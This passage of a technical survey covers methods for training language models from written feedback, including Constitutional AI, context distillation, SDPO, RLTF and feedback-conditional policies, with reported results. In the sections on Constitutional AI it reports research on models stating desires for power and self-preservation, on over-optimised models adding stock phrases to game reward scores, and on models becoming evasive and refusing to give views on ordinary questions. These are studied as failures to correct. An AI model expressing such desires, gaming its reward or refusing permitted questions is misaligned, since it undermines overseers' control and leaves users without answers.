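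In one version of the training, each number appeared only with inputs from its own task. The student chose the right answer 68 per cent of the time with the right number, but also 61 per cent of the time with the wrong one. It had mostly learned to recognise a task by its inputs and ignore the number. In the other version, every number appeared with inputs from all four tasks. Accuracy with the right number was almost the same, at 70 per cent, but accuracy with the wrong number fell to 16 per cent, as it should.

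Context distillation is still in use. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) calls safety and alignment prompts prime candidates for it, and treats distilling over many queries as more robust than distilling from a single one.

### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

A model may break a rule in its first answer and still be able to repair the answer when someone points to the rule. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this to train a model to be harmless without any human judgments of which answers were harmful. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. Each consists of a request for a critique and a request for a revision. They started with a model that human feedback had trained only to be helpful, so it would also help with harmful requests. The supervised stage has five steps:

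1. The helpful model answers a prompt that someone wrote to provoke a harmful answer. In one example, the user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it.
2. The model receives a critique request, drawn at random from the principles. It might ask in what ways the answer is harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. The model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
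3. The model receives the matching revision request, which asks it to remove the harmful content. The new answer advises against the hacking and mentions privacy and the legal risk.
4. The critique and revision are repeated on the new answer with another random principle, until there are four revisions.
5. A pretrained model, which has not yet had any training as an assistant, learns by SFT to give the revised answers to the original prompts. The principles and critiques are not in the training examples.

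The last step resembles context distillation, because the principle shapes the target answer but is left out of the training prompt. Bai and colleagues trained on all four revisions for each prompt, whereas ILF kept only the best of several refinements. They used 182,831 harmful prompts, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a model, which gave about 731,000 revised answers. To keep the new model helpful, they added about 271,000 of the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

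Bai and colleagues measured the effect of repeated revision by scoring the answers with reward models trained on human choices. The harmlessness score rose with each revision, and the helpfulness score fell. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content, while the benefit of later revisions was less obvious. They warn that the reward model's scores are less reliable at the high end, so the later gains may be partly due to scoring error. Using more principles made no clear difference to the harmlessness score.

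When Bai and colleagues skipped the critiques and asked for a revision straight away, small models produced more harmful revisions, but for large models the difference was barely noticeable. The largest model, with 52 billion weights, often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers. According to Tayal and colleagues, self-correction works less well when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer, and here one model wrote both the answers and the critiques. But the revision request already specifies what to remove, so a good revision doesn't depend on a good critique. In the ILF code study the feedback mattered more, because nothing else identified the bug. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques mainly because they may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

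### What the preference stage adds

Crowdworkers who compared the models in conversation judged the model from the supervised stage less harmful than the one trained only to be helpful, but more harmful than the one trained on human judgments of both helpfulness and harm. It was also less helpful than either.

In the next stage, a feedback model uses the principles to compare answers. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and the feedback model receives both with a question such as which one "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Its probabilities for the two options, scaled to add up to 1, become the label. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of these comparisons, which replaced human judgments of harm, with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. They trained a reward model on the combined data and continued with reinforcement learning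 as in RLHF.

Crowdworkers found the resulting model significantly less harmful than both the supervised model and the models trained with human feedback. The comparison with the human-feedback models was somewhat uneven, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that evaded the question. The human judgments of harm used to train those models were collected earlier, without that instruction, and Bai and colleagues think they probably rewarded evasiveness.

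Reinforcement learning also brought a new failure. Bai and colleagues report that models trained too much could be "overly harsh in responding to harmful prompts", and could also add stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to their answers to most of the prompts designed to provoke harm. One such model, asked whether white people are superior to other races, rejected the idea and then assured the user of their worth. This is a common result of optimising a score too hard, because a phrase that raises the score a little in many conversations ends up in nearly all of them.

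Bai and colleagues tried several remedies. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, used all 16 principles to produce the labels, and kept the feedback model's probabilities instead of rounding them to 0 or 1. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so they restricted them to the range 0.4 to 0.6. This made the training gentler because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 0.99 corresponds to a difference of 4.6 between the rewards of the two answers, and a label of 0.6 to a difference of only 0.4. The researchers judged most of these remedies by reading the answers, so it's unclear how much each one helped.

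### Specific principles or one broad principle

Someone who writes a constitution has to decide how detailed its principles should be. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compared detailed principles with the single principle of doing what is best for humanity. There were four detailed principles for each of five traits: a model's stated desires for power, for self-preservation, for self-replication and for an identity of its own, and its tendency to take risks.

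The researchers trained two reward models on the same questions and pairs of answers, one using the detailed principles and the other using the broad one. They trained a third using the broad principle and 97,706 more varied questions. They then measured how often each model scored a harmless answer higher than a risky one.

The detailed principles worked a little better on average, though the broad one nearly matched them on some traits. The broad principle did worst on the desire for an identity, where the reward models scored the harmless answer higher only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to the good of humanity. The broad principle was also effective only in the largest model, which had 175 billion weights. The size needed in 2023 is a poor guide to what smaller models can do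 now, but the result suggests that a model must be more capable to apply a vague principle than a detailed one.

The broad principle did better than the detailed ones on ordinary harmful content, such as toxic or illegal advice. Even without examples chosen for that kind of harm, the reward model with the varied questions beat one trained on human judgments of harm.

Kundu and colleagues then used the broad principle for reinforcement learning. When they added human comparisons of helpfulness, the resulting model was as helpful as one trained with ordinary Constitutional AI and nearly as harmless, and it expressed much less desire for power or survival. Without those comparisons, the model became evasive after about 250 training steps. Both versions also stopped expressing views on almost any subject, although the principle does not require political neutrality. When asked whether it would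 say that immigrants should be welcome, the version trained with helpfulness data replied that AI systems should not express opinions on such issues.

The principle was slightly less general than its summary suggests. Kundu and colleagues used nine versions of it, and three refer directly to the AI's own interests, goals or desires. They also generated the varied questions from a list of problematic traits that included the original five. The experiment therefore shows that one broad idea can replace separate principles for each trait, but not that a model could work out the relevant traits from "do what's best for humanity" alone.

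The broad principle also doesn't define what is good for humanity, so that depends on the model's interpretation. Kundu and colleagues call this a potentially huge problem, since the interpretation presumably comes from the training data and may vary with language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the resulting bias may be hard to detect before the model is in use. Detailed principles make more of these choices explicit, and they gave better control over the particular harms they named.

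### Can a model correct a fault it doesn't recognise?

Following a moral rule and recognising when an answer breaks it are separate abilities. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested both with questions about stereotypes. In one, Mark and Margaret see a child crying alone in a playground, and the question is who lacks empathy. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. In the correction test, the model answers the question with an added instruction to avoid bias and stereotypes. In the diagnosis test, it has to say whether a text that gives a biased answer contains a stereotype about a particular group. A model passed the diagnosis test for only 63 to 67 per cent of the questions it answered correctly in the correction test.

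Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned models on short texts with up to three parts. The context describes the situation, the statement says that a stereotype exists, and the action says what to do, for example to treat men and women equally. These are constructed passages, not dialogues in which someone corrects the model. The experiments covered two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion weights, and five kinds of stereotype. In nine of these ten cases, leaving out the statement worked at least as well as any other combination of parts. The models evidently didn't need to learn that a stereotype was present in order to avoid it.

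The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after training for correction. The correction figures are for texts with a context and an action.

| Stereotype | 1B correction | 1B diagnosis | 3B correction | 3B diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 76.7 → 84.1 | 49.4 → 53.7 | 84.1 → 92.0 | 61.1 → 54.8 |
| Nationality | 75.7 → 81.0 | 49.3 → 50.3 | 90.7 → 96.3 | 63.3 → 54.0 |
| Gender | 83.8 → 87.3 | 48.8 → 47.9 | 89.1 → 94.2 | 62.5 → 58.4 |
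| Socio-economic status | 68.2 → 71.9 | 52.1 → 50.6 | 80.7 → 86.8 | 60.9 → 78.7 |
| Disability | 87.5 → 88.2 | 50.0 → 65.1 | 90.8 → 95.4 | 55.9 → 59.2 |

Correction improved in every case, but diagnosis got worse in five of ten. Liu and colleagues conclude that the two abilities conflict, because the models learn to correct themselves through shortcuts that involve no awareness of stereotypes. The evidence for a conflict comes mainly from the larger model, whose diagnosis scores fell by 4 to 9 points on three kinds of stereotype. The smaller model scored close to chance on most of the diagnosis questions from the start, and its two losses were under 2 points.

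The larger model also handled stereotypes that were not in the training texts better. After training on all five kinds together, it improved on questions about sexual orientation, physical appearance and religion. The smaller model fell from 80.6 to 75.9 per cent on sexual orientation and from 81.8 to 77.5 per cent on religion, and stayed the same on physical appearance. The larger model's improvement is hard to interpret, because a model that had only learned to choose "not answerable" would also do well on questions like the one about Mark and Margaret, whatever the group.

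### Written principles in current training

Anthropic has since replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons for them. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls the document a crucial part of training but says Claude's outputs may not always live up to it. According to Techzine's *Anthropic publishes new constitution for AI model Claude*, the document is part of the training data, and models also use it to generate more data, for example by simulating conversations in which its guidelines apply. The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* also reports its use for synthetic data. Techzine adds, second-hand, that OpenAI has a comparable document in the training data for GPT-5.

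Anthropic describes *Claude's Constitution*, on the page that hosts it, as the final authority with which all other guidance and training should agree. It applies to the general-access Claude models, but not fully to some specialised ones. Anthropic also promises to report where Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions, for instance in the system cards that accompany its models.

The change from rules to reasons rests on Anthropic's view, quoted in VICE's *Claude’s Creator Wrote a Constitution for Claude* (2026), that models "need to understand why we want them to behave in certain ways". The older experiments offer only indirect evidence. Snell and colleagues distilled explanations of why example answers were right or wrong, and the student tended to gain most on the tasks where the explanations had helped the teacher (a correlation of 0.75 over ten tasks). Liu and colleagues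 got a worse result when they expanded the statement in their training texts into an account of how a stereotype arose. The 1B model's accuracy on gender questions fell to 70.2 per cent, from 83.8 before training. But that account explained a stereotype's history rather than the reason for a rule, and the model was far smaller than those Anthropic trains.

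## How can a model teach itself after reading the feedback?

Context distillation starts from a rule that exists before the model answers, whereas a critique comes afterwards and concerns one particular answer. ILF uses the critique to produce a better answer and trains on that, but nothing in the new text marks the part that the critique was about. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which applies the critique to the original answer instead. The model re-evaluates that answer with the feedback in its prompt, and the change in each token's probability becomes the training signal. Research on this idea has mostly used feedback from programs and other models rather than from people, although later work has applied it to users' replies in conversation.

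### One score for a whole answer

SDPO addresses a weakness in the usual way of training models to program and to solve mathematical problems. In these subjects a computer can check the answers, so training needs no reward model. The standard algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek developed. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The advantage of an answer is the difference between its reward and the group's average:

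$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in an answer with a negative one. If two of eight programs pass their tests, each token in those two gets an advantage of 0.75, and each token in the other six gets −0.25. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li, 2026) gives a version that divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which turns them into 1.73 and −0.58.

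When a program fails because of one wrong character, GRPO gives its correct parts the same negative advantage as the wrong character. GRPO can find the wrong character only statistically, over many answers. If all eight programs fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, even if the computer returned eight detailed error messages.

### How SDPO uses the feedback

SDPO keeps GRPO's groups of answers but replaces the advantages. One training step goes as follows:

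1. The model writes several answers to a question $x$.
2. Each answer $y$ receives feedback $z$, for example an error message.
3. The same model receives the question and the feedback, and computes how probable each token of its old answer now is. It doesn't write a new answer.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards its probabilities with the feedback.

The model acts as the self-teacher when its prompt includes the feedback and as the student when it doesn't. The third step takes little extra time, because a model can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in an existing text at once, whereas it has to generate a new text one token at a time.

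The loss compares the two distributions at every position of the old answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Bigl[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\text{sg}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z, y_{<t})\bigr)\bigr]\Bigr].$$

The stop-gradient operator, $\text{sg}$, makes the training program treat the teacher's probabilities as fixed numbers. The teacher and the student have the same weights, so without the stop-gradient, training could also reduce the loss by making the teacher more like the student, and the model would then learn to ignore feedback.

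Here the student writes the practice answers, instead of the teacher as in context distillation, so training is on-policy and deals with the mistakes the model makes. The student's distribution also comes first in the KL divergence, so the loss is large where the student assigns high probability to text to which the teacher assigns low probability.

### A signal for each token

The gradient of the loss shows what happens to individual tokens. For one position, let $p(v)$ be the student's probability for token $v$ and $q(v)$ the teacher's. The divergence is $\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$. Since $q$ is fixed, its gradient is

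$$\sum_v \nabla p(v) \log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} + \sum_v \nabla p(v).$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0 and the second sum disappears. Because $\nabla p(v) = p(v)\,\nabla \log p(v)$, what remains is

$$-\sum_v p(v)\,A(v)\,\nabla \log p(v), \qquad A(v) = \log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}.$$

$A(v)$ is the token's advantage, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the teacher to its probability under the student. It is positive if the feedback made the token more probable and negative if the feedback made it less probable. A developer who already has a program for GRPO mainly needs to replace its advantages with these. The derivation treats the old answer as fixed, so it ignores that changing an early token would change the text after it. Hübotter and colleagues also tried a gradient that accounts for this, but found no measurable benefit.

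In one example of the method, the request was for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, answered with a function that returns `list(range(1, n + 1))`. In Python, `range` stops just before its second number, so this list includes n. The feedback was "Don't include n." When the model recomputed the probability of each token in its answer with this feedback in the prompt, most probabilities hardly changed. The large changes were in the returned range, which should be corrected to `range(1, n)`.

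Suppose, using invented numbers, that after `range(1, n` the student gives the plus sign a probability of 0.60, the closing bracket 0.35 and all other tokens together 0.05. With the feedback in the prompt, the teacher gives them 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The plus sign then has an advantage of $\ln(0.05/0.60)$, about −2.5, and the bracket $\ln(0.90/0.35)$, about 0.9. Training makes the plus sign less probable and the bracket more probable, although the bracket was not in the answer. At the next position the text already contains the plus sign, so the teacher will probably continue with "1", as the student did. That token gets an advantage near zero, so the penalty stays where the answer first went wrong. GRPO would give the same negative advantage to every token in the function, including `def` and `return`.

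The example also shows a risk. The user asked for the numbers from 1 to n, so the first answer was correct, and the feedback changed the request. The loss trains the student to leave out n when it sees the original request without the feedback, which is desirable only if the user wanted the correction to apply to later requests too.

### What the experiments found

The main experiment used 131 programming-contest questions from LiveCodeBench v6. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9 per cent of them before training, 41.2 per cent after GRPO and 48.8 per cent after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Hübotter and colleagues trained and evaluated the model on the same questions. Half of each question's tests provided feedback during training, and the full set determined the final accuracy. The scores therefore measure how well the model learned to solve these questions,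 not how well it would do on new ones. For the same reason, it means little that the SDPO-trained model scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger 2025 model that scored 40.5 per cent on the public leaderboard.

SDPO might outperform GRPO because it uses more of the information in the feedback or because it gives each token its own signal. To separate these effects, the researchers averaged SDPO's token advantages into one number per answer. This version did worse than full SDPO but better than GRPO, so both the extra information and the per-token signal helped.

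If another answer in the group had solved the question, the teacher's prompt contained that correct program as feedback. The standard prompt included the test output only when every attempt had failed. Hübotter and colleagues compared how different kinds of feedback affected the teacher before training and the student after 60 training steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Feedback in the teacher's prompt | Teacher before training | Student after training |
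|---|---|---|
| Test output | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| A correct program by the same model | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, and the old answer | 39.3 | 44.5 |

GRPO's 41.2 per cent came after 80 steps, so it isn't strictly comparable, but the test output alone doesn't seem to give SDPO a clear lead. Much of the result comes from the correct programs, which the model writes itself but the tests have to identify. A user who writes "this summary misses the point" doesn't identify a good summary.

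Hübotter and colleagues also ran experiments without written feedback. They trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Instruct on questions about four sciences and on choosing the right software tool for a request. The only information was whether an answer was correct, and SDPO used correct answers from the same group as feedback on the others. After five hours of training, average accuracy was 70.2 per cent with SDPO and 66.6 per cent with GRPO, though GRPO did better in three of the ten combinations of model and task. Olmo's chemistry scores, 80.0 per cent with SDPO and 56.7 per cent with GRPO, account for about 70 per cent of the average difference. When the researchers tuned the settings separately for each task, the gap between Olmo's chemistry scores shrank to 12 points.

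SDPO also made the answers in these experiments about a third as long as GRPO's. On one chemistry question, the model trained with GRPO wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and chose the wrong option, while the model trained with SDPO chose the right one in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues regard the text that SDPO removes as superficial reasoning. But a model that has seen a correct answer is less likely to express doubt, and a student that copies its probabilities may learn to sound certain when it shouldn't. Cui and colleagues cite an analysis that found this effect in self-distillation. The analysis also found that results improved on the training subject but got worse on other subjects.

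### Stability and the size of the model

The teacher changes along with the student, so errors can reinforce themselves. Without any safeguard, training on the programming questions eventually broke down, and its best accuracy was 36.1 per cent. One remedy is to give the teacher its own weights $\theta'$, which follow the student's slowly. After each step they become

$$\theta' \leftarrow 0.99\,\theta' + 0.01\,\theta.$$

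This raised the best accuracy to 49.3 per cent. Mixing the current teacher's probabilities with the initial teacher's gave 50.6 per cent, and keeping the initial teacher throughout gave 48.8 per cent. Letting the teacher improve therefore helped only slightly, but it was essential to keep it from changing quickly.

The other safeguard replaces the KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the student's and the teacher's distributions, measures the KL divergence from each to that average, and takes the mean of the two results. The KL divergence can become arbitrarily large when the teacher gives a token a probability close to zero, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69. For the invented probabilities above, the KL divergence is 1.16 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.20. The science and tool experiments used this safeguard, but the main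 programming experiment, which produced the 48.8 per cent, did not.

SDPO also needs a model that can use feedback in its prompt. It beat GRPO by a small margin with the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion weights, and by more with the larger ones. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older model, it did worse than GRPO. If a model misunderstands the feedback, the changes in its token probabilities don't reliably show what was wrong. Averaging the two methods' advantages, with a weight of 0.9 on GRPO's, helped the smallest Qwen3 model but was slightly worse than SDPO alone for Qwen3-8B. Hübotter and colleagues expect stronger models to benefit more, but did not test any above 8 billion weights.

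### Marking an error without knowing the answer

A teacher may be able to point out a mistake even if it can't solve the problem. Hübotter and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on 19 hard programming questions, one at a time, updating the weights after every 16 attempts. For 15 of the questions, the initial self-teacher never produced a correct program when they let it write one.

On the nine hardest questions, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2 per cent of runs. Sampling repeatedly from the unchanged model succeeded in 41.5 per cent, and keeping the feedback in the prompt instead of training on it succeeded in 35.6 per cent. GRPO could not have helped before the first success, because until then all its advantages are zero. SDPO modestly reduced the average number of attempts per question, from 2,180 with repeated sampling to 1,739, counting unsuccessful runs as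 2,750. On several questions, SDPO was slower than repeated sampling.

These runs show why scoring the old answer can be better than training on a new one. If the teacher can't write a correct program, SFT has no correct program to train on. But the teacher may still lower the probability of the line that caused the error, and the student then avoids that line in its next attempts.

Scoring the old answer also worked better than fine-tuning on a new one across the full set of 131 questions. The researchers had the initial self-teacher write new programs and fine-tuned the student on those that passed the tests, much as ILF does. This reached 42.7 per cent, compared with 48.8 for SDPO, and required twice as many generated programs. The model also lost slightly more of its other abilities. SDPO also reached 48.8 per cent with the teacher fixed at its initial state, so updating the teacher doesn't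 explain its lead. A more likely explanation is that the new programs differ from the student's own in many ways besides the correction, and fine-tuning raises the probability of all their tokens.

### Training on the second answer

New answers can still be useful if training also accounts for their quality. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) call their approach reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF) in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. The model writes a first answer $y_0$, receives a critique $z$, and writes a second answer $y_1$ with $y_0$ and $z$ in its prompt. As in ILF, training then changes the probability of $y_1$ given the question alone.

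This method, RLTF-SD (for self-distillation), needs a reward $R$ as well as the critique. For a group of $N$ first and second answers, the update to the weights follows

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1^i \mid x), \qquad A_i = R(x, y_1^i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(x, y_0^j).$$

The advantage of each second answer is its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. GRPO's usual formula would subtract the average reward of the second answers instead, which fails when critiques work well. Suppose two of eight first answers are correct, and all eight second answers are. The usual formula would give every second answer an advantage of 0, and the model would learn nothing, whereas subtracting the first answers' average gives each an advantage of 0.75. Unlike SDPO, this method gives all tokens in an answer the same advantage, so the critique affects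 training only through the answers it leads to.

The model writes its second answers with the critique in its prompt, so in theory the update needs importance weights, as in the derivation of ILF. Each weight is the answer's probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. RLTF-SD omits the weights because this ratio becomes extreme for long answers. If each of 200 tokens is 3 per cent less probable without the critique, the ratio is $0.97^{200}$, about 0.002, and a few answers with much higher ratios dominate the update. Song and colleagues found that training with these weights was unstable, even when they capped them. Omitting the weights biases the update but makes it far less noisy.

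SFT on only the correct second answers also did worse than RLTF-SD. It doesn't use second answers that are still wrong, whereas RLTF-SD makes them less probable. SFT also gives a correct answer the same weight whether the question was easy or hard for the model.

### Predicting the critique

The other method, RLTF-FM (for feedback modelling), trains the model to write the critique itself. Along with ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers, it minimises

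$$-\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x, y_0),$$

where the prompt contains the question and the first answer and asks for a critique. This is a modern form of Weston's forward prediction. Song and colleagues explain its benefit by the scarcity of rewards. If a model succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$, it takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ answers to estimate even one component of the reward's gradient reliably. A critique, by contrast, provides words to learn from after every failure.

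In the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, learned from critiques written by Qwen3-235B. The tasks included logic puzzles, such as working out which characters always lie (Knights and Knaves), mathematics and creative writing. The table shows the quality of the model's first answers, written without a critique. Creative writing is scored from 1 to 10 and the other tasks in per cent.

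| Task | Before training | GRPO, one answer | GRPO, two answers | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

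The column for GRPO with two answers shows a model that also received critiques before its second answer, but was rewarded only for good answers. On two of the three puzzles, its first answers were no better than those of a model trained with GRPO without critiques. So a model can learn to respond well to criticism without learning to give better first answers.

The gains were much larger on the puzzles than in mathematics. Song and colleagues attribute this to the closer match between the puzzles' training and test questions. The gains were again smaller on WritingBench, which includes kinds of writing that were not in the training data, than on LitBench. Language models graded the responses in both writing tests, so a high score may partly reflect what models rate highly rather than what readers would.

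The researchers tested whether the words mattered by replacing the critique with a sentence that stated only whether the first answer was correct. RLTF-SD then did worse on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500. The critiques evidently contained useful information, but the critic was about thirty times the size of the learner, so some of the improvement may be knowledge passed on from a stronger model. A critic of the learner's size could not supply that knowledge.

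A model trained with RLTF-FM can also criticise its own answers once training is over. In tests with up to five rounds of self-criticism and revision, its answers improved further, but most of the gain came in the first few rounds.

SDPO and RLTF were tested on different models and tasks, so their scores don't show which is better. Song and colleagues point out that a program's error messages, which SDPO learned from, are often still available when someone uses the model, since the model can run its code and read them. People's comments usually aren't available then, so it is more important to learn from them during training. Song and colleagues also expect real feedback to be noisy or subjective and to need filtering.

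### Why a reference solution also changes correct steps

A critique may be at least as good as a complete correct solution as feedback for a self-teacher, even though it contains less information. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compares the two on math problems. The learner, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote its solutions in numbered steps. The self-teacher's prompt contained either a reference solution or a step-by-step critique of the learner's solution by QwQ-32B, a larger model. The critic was instructed to copy correct steps word for word and to rewrite incorrect ones while staying as close as possible to the learner's reasoning. The learner was trained through a LoRA adapter, and the teacher was the same model with the adapter switched off, so the teacher's weights never changed.

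Step-by-step critiques gave the highest average accuracy, 35.83 per cent, compared with 30.56 per cent for reference solutions and 19.72 per cent for GRPO. These averages are based on twelve answers to each of 30 test problems.

The token advantages may explain why. In an invented example, a learner starts to solve $2x + 6 = 10$ with "Subtract 6 from both sides", while the reference solution starts with "Divide both sides by 2". Both steps are correct, but once the teacher has read the reference solution, its probability for "Subtract" might fall from 0.70 to 0.10. The token then has an advantage of about −1.9, and training makes a correct step less likely. Differences in notation and phrasing have the same effect. Kara and Ersoy found negative advantages on nearly all tokens with the reference solution, even when the learner's whole solution was correct. With the step-by-step critique, the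 advantages were positive on correct steps and strongly negative just after an error.

The accuracy figures are less certain than this explanation. The test had only 360 answers, and 5.27 points correspond to 19 of them. Kara and Ersoy also used the same 30 problems to pick the best saved version of each model separately for each measure, which tends to exaggerate scores. They chose problems that the learner rarely solved and the critic could solve, which favours self-distillation. At the end of training, self-distillation led GRPO by about 8 points. The self-teacher did not see the reference solution when it had the critique, but the critic did.

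The wording of the critique also mattered. When the critic wrote only "This step is correct" instead of copying the step, the teacher assigned lower probabilities to the learner's wording, and correct steps again got negative advantages. Kara and Ersoy suggest that the positive advantages come from a copying mechanism in language models. When the beginning of a passage from earlier in the prompt appears again, a model tends to continue it in the same way. If so, the critic determines which steps are correct, and the teacher turns those judgments into token probabilities largely by copying.

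Copying also explains why Hübotter and colleagues got worse results when they put the whole old answer in the teacher's prompt. The teacher then tended to repeat the old answer, including its mistakes. Its new programs produced the same test output as the old ones 30 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent otherwise. A critique that copies only the correct steps avoids this, but people seldom write corrections that way. Someone who writes "the third step is wrong" doesn't usually quote the first two, so in a long answer a self-teacher might also lower the probability of steps that the person didn't object to.

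## Can the feedback itself be a condition, a prediction target or a reward?

Fine-tuning on rewrites needs a better answer to imitate, and self-distillation needs a model whose probabilities improve when it reads the feedback. A developer can instead put the feedback in front of the answer it describes, so that the model learns which answers get praise, or train the model to write the feedback itself. Another model can also turn the feedback into labels or numbers for an ordinary training method.

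### Feedback as a condition

Chain of Hindsight (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) trained a model on texts that paired answers with remarks about their quality, then asked it for a good answer. ALT (Lloret et al., 2024) kept written feedback in the training context, whereas ILF had left it out. Tayal and colleagues credit ALT with showing that a model can learn an explicit mapping from critique to correction.

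The most developed version is the feedback-conditional policy (FCP) of Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*. The original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and a critic writes feedback $z$ on it. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\right].$$

The formula contains the same conditional probability as the self-teacher, but $z$ has a different role. The self-teacher reads criticism of an earlier answer and should do better. In FCP, $z$ describes $y$ itself, so the words "incoherent and incomplete" come before an answer that really is incoherent and incomplete. With enough data, the trained model approaches the distribution given by Bayes' rule:

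$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(z \mid x, y).$$

One of Luo and colleagues' examples is a request for a Python function, `flatten(lst)`, that returns a flat list of integers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model writes a correct but long function 60 per cent of the time, a compact one with a bug 38 per cent, and a correct and compact one 2 per cent. Suppose also that the critic labels these functions "correct and compact" in 5, 1 and 90 per cent of cases respectively. According to the formula, putting "correct and compact" in the prompt raises the probability of the correct and compact function from 2 to about 35 per cent.

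In this case, most training examples would be long functions labelled "correct but long-winded" and broken ones labelled "compact but wrong". Luo and colleagues hope the model can combine the positive parts of such mixed remarks, as an image generator can draw a banana surfing after seeing bananas on tables and people on surfboards. Their tests don't check this directly, because the conditions came from the pool of feedback collected for training.

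Training had two stages. In the offline stage, Qwen2.5-7B wrote eight answers to each maths problem. The researchers dropped problems where the answers were all right or all wrong, and kept one right and one wrong answer to each remaining problem. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote the feedback. In the online stage, Qwen received new problems, each preceded by praise, and wrote four answers to each. GPT-5-nano assessed these answers, and Qwen was trained on them with the new feedback in place of the praise. For example, a wrong answer written after the words "accurate and clear" was paired with GPT-5-nano's criticism of it.

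The table shows average accuracy in per cent on five maths tests and three tests of general reasoning.

| Training | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| SFT on correct answers | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| FCP, offline only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| SFT on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| FCP, offline and online | 38.7 | 47.8 |

The full method matched the best reward-based result in each column; a lead of 0.3 points is too small to matter much. The condition strongly affected the answers. On one set of 500 maths problems, accuracy was 68.5 per cent with praise in the prompt and 17.1 per cent with harsh criticism. In the online stage, concise answers earned more praise for conciseness, so the answers kept getting shorter. This made training unstable until the researchers removed remarks about length.

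FCP relies partly on the prompt to get the desired behavior. Luo and colleagues put a randomly chosen piece of praise before every test question, and a particular correction doesn't automatically become the model's default. A model trained this way on complaints about emojis in emails would learn what the emails that drew complaints look like, but someone would still have to ask it for emails without emojis.

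### Feedback as a prediction target

Critique fine-tuning reverses the roles of answer and feedback. The model sees a question and an answer, and training minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x, y).$$

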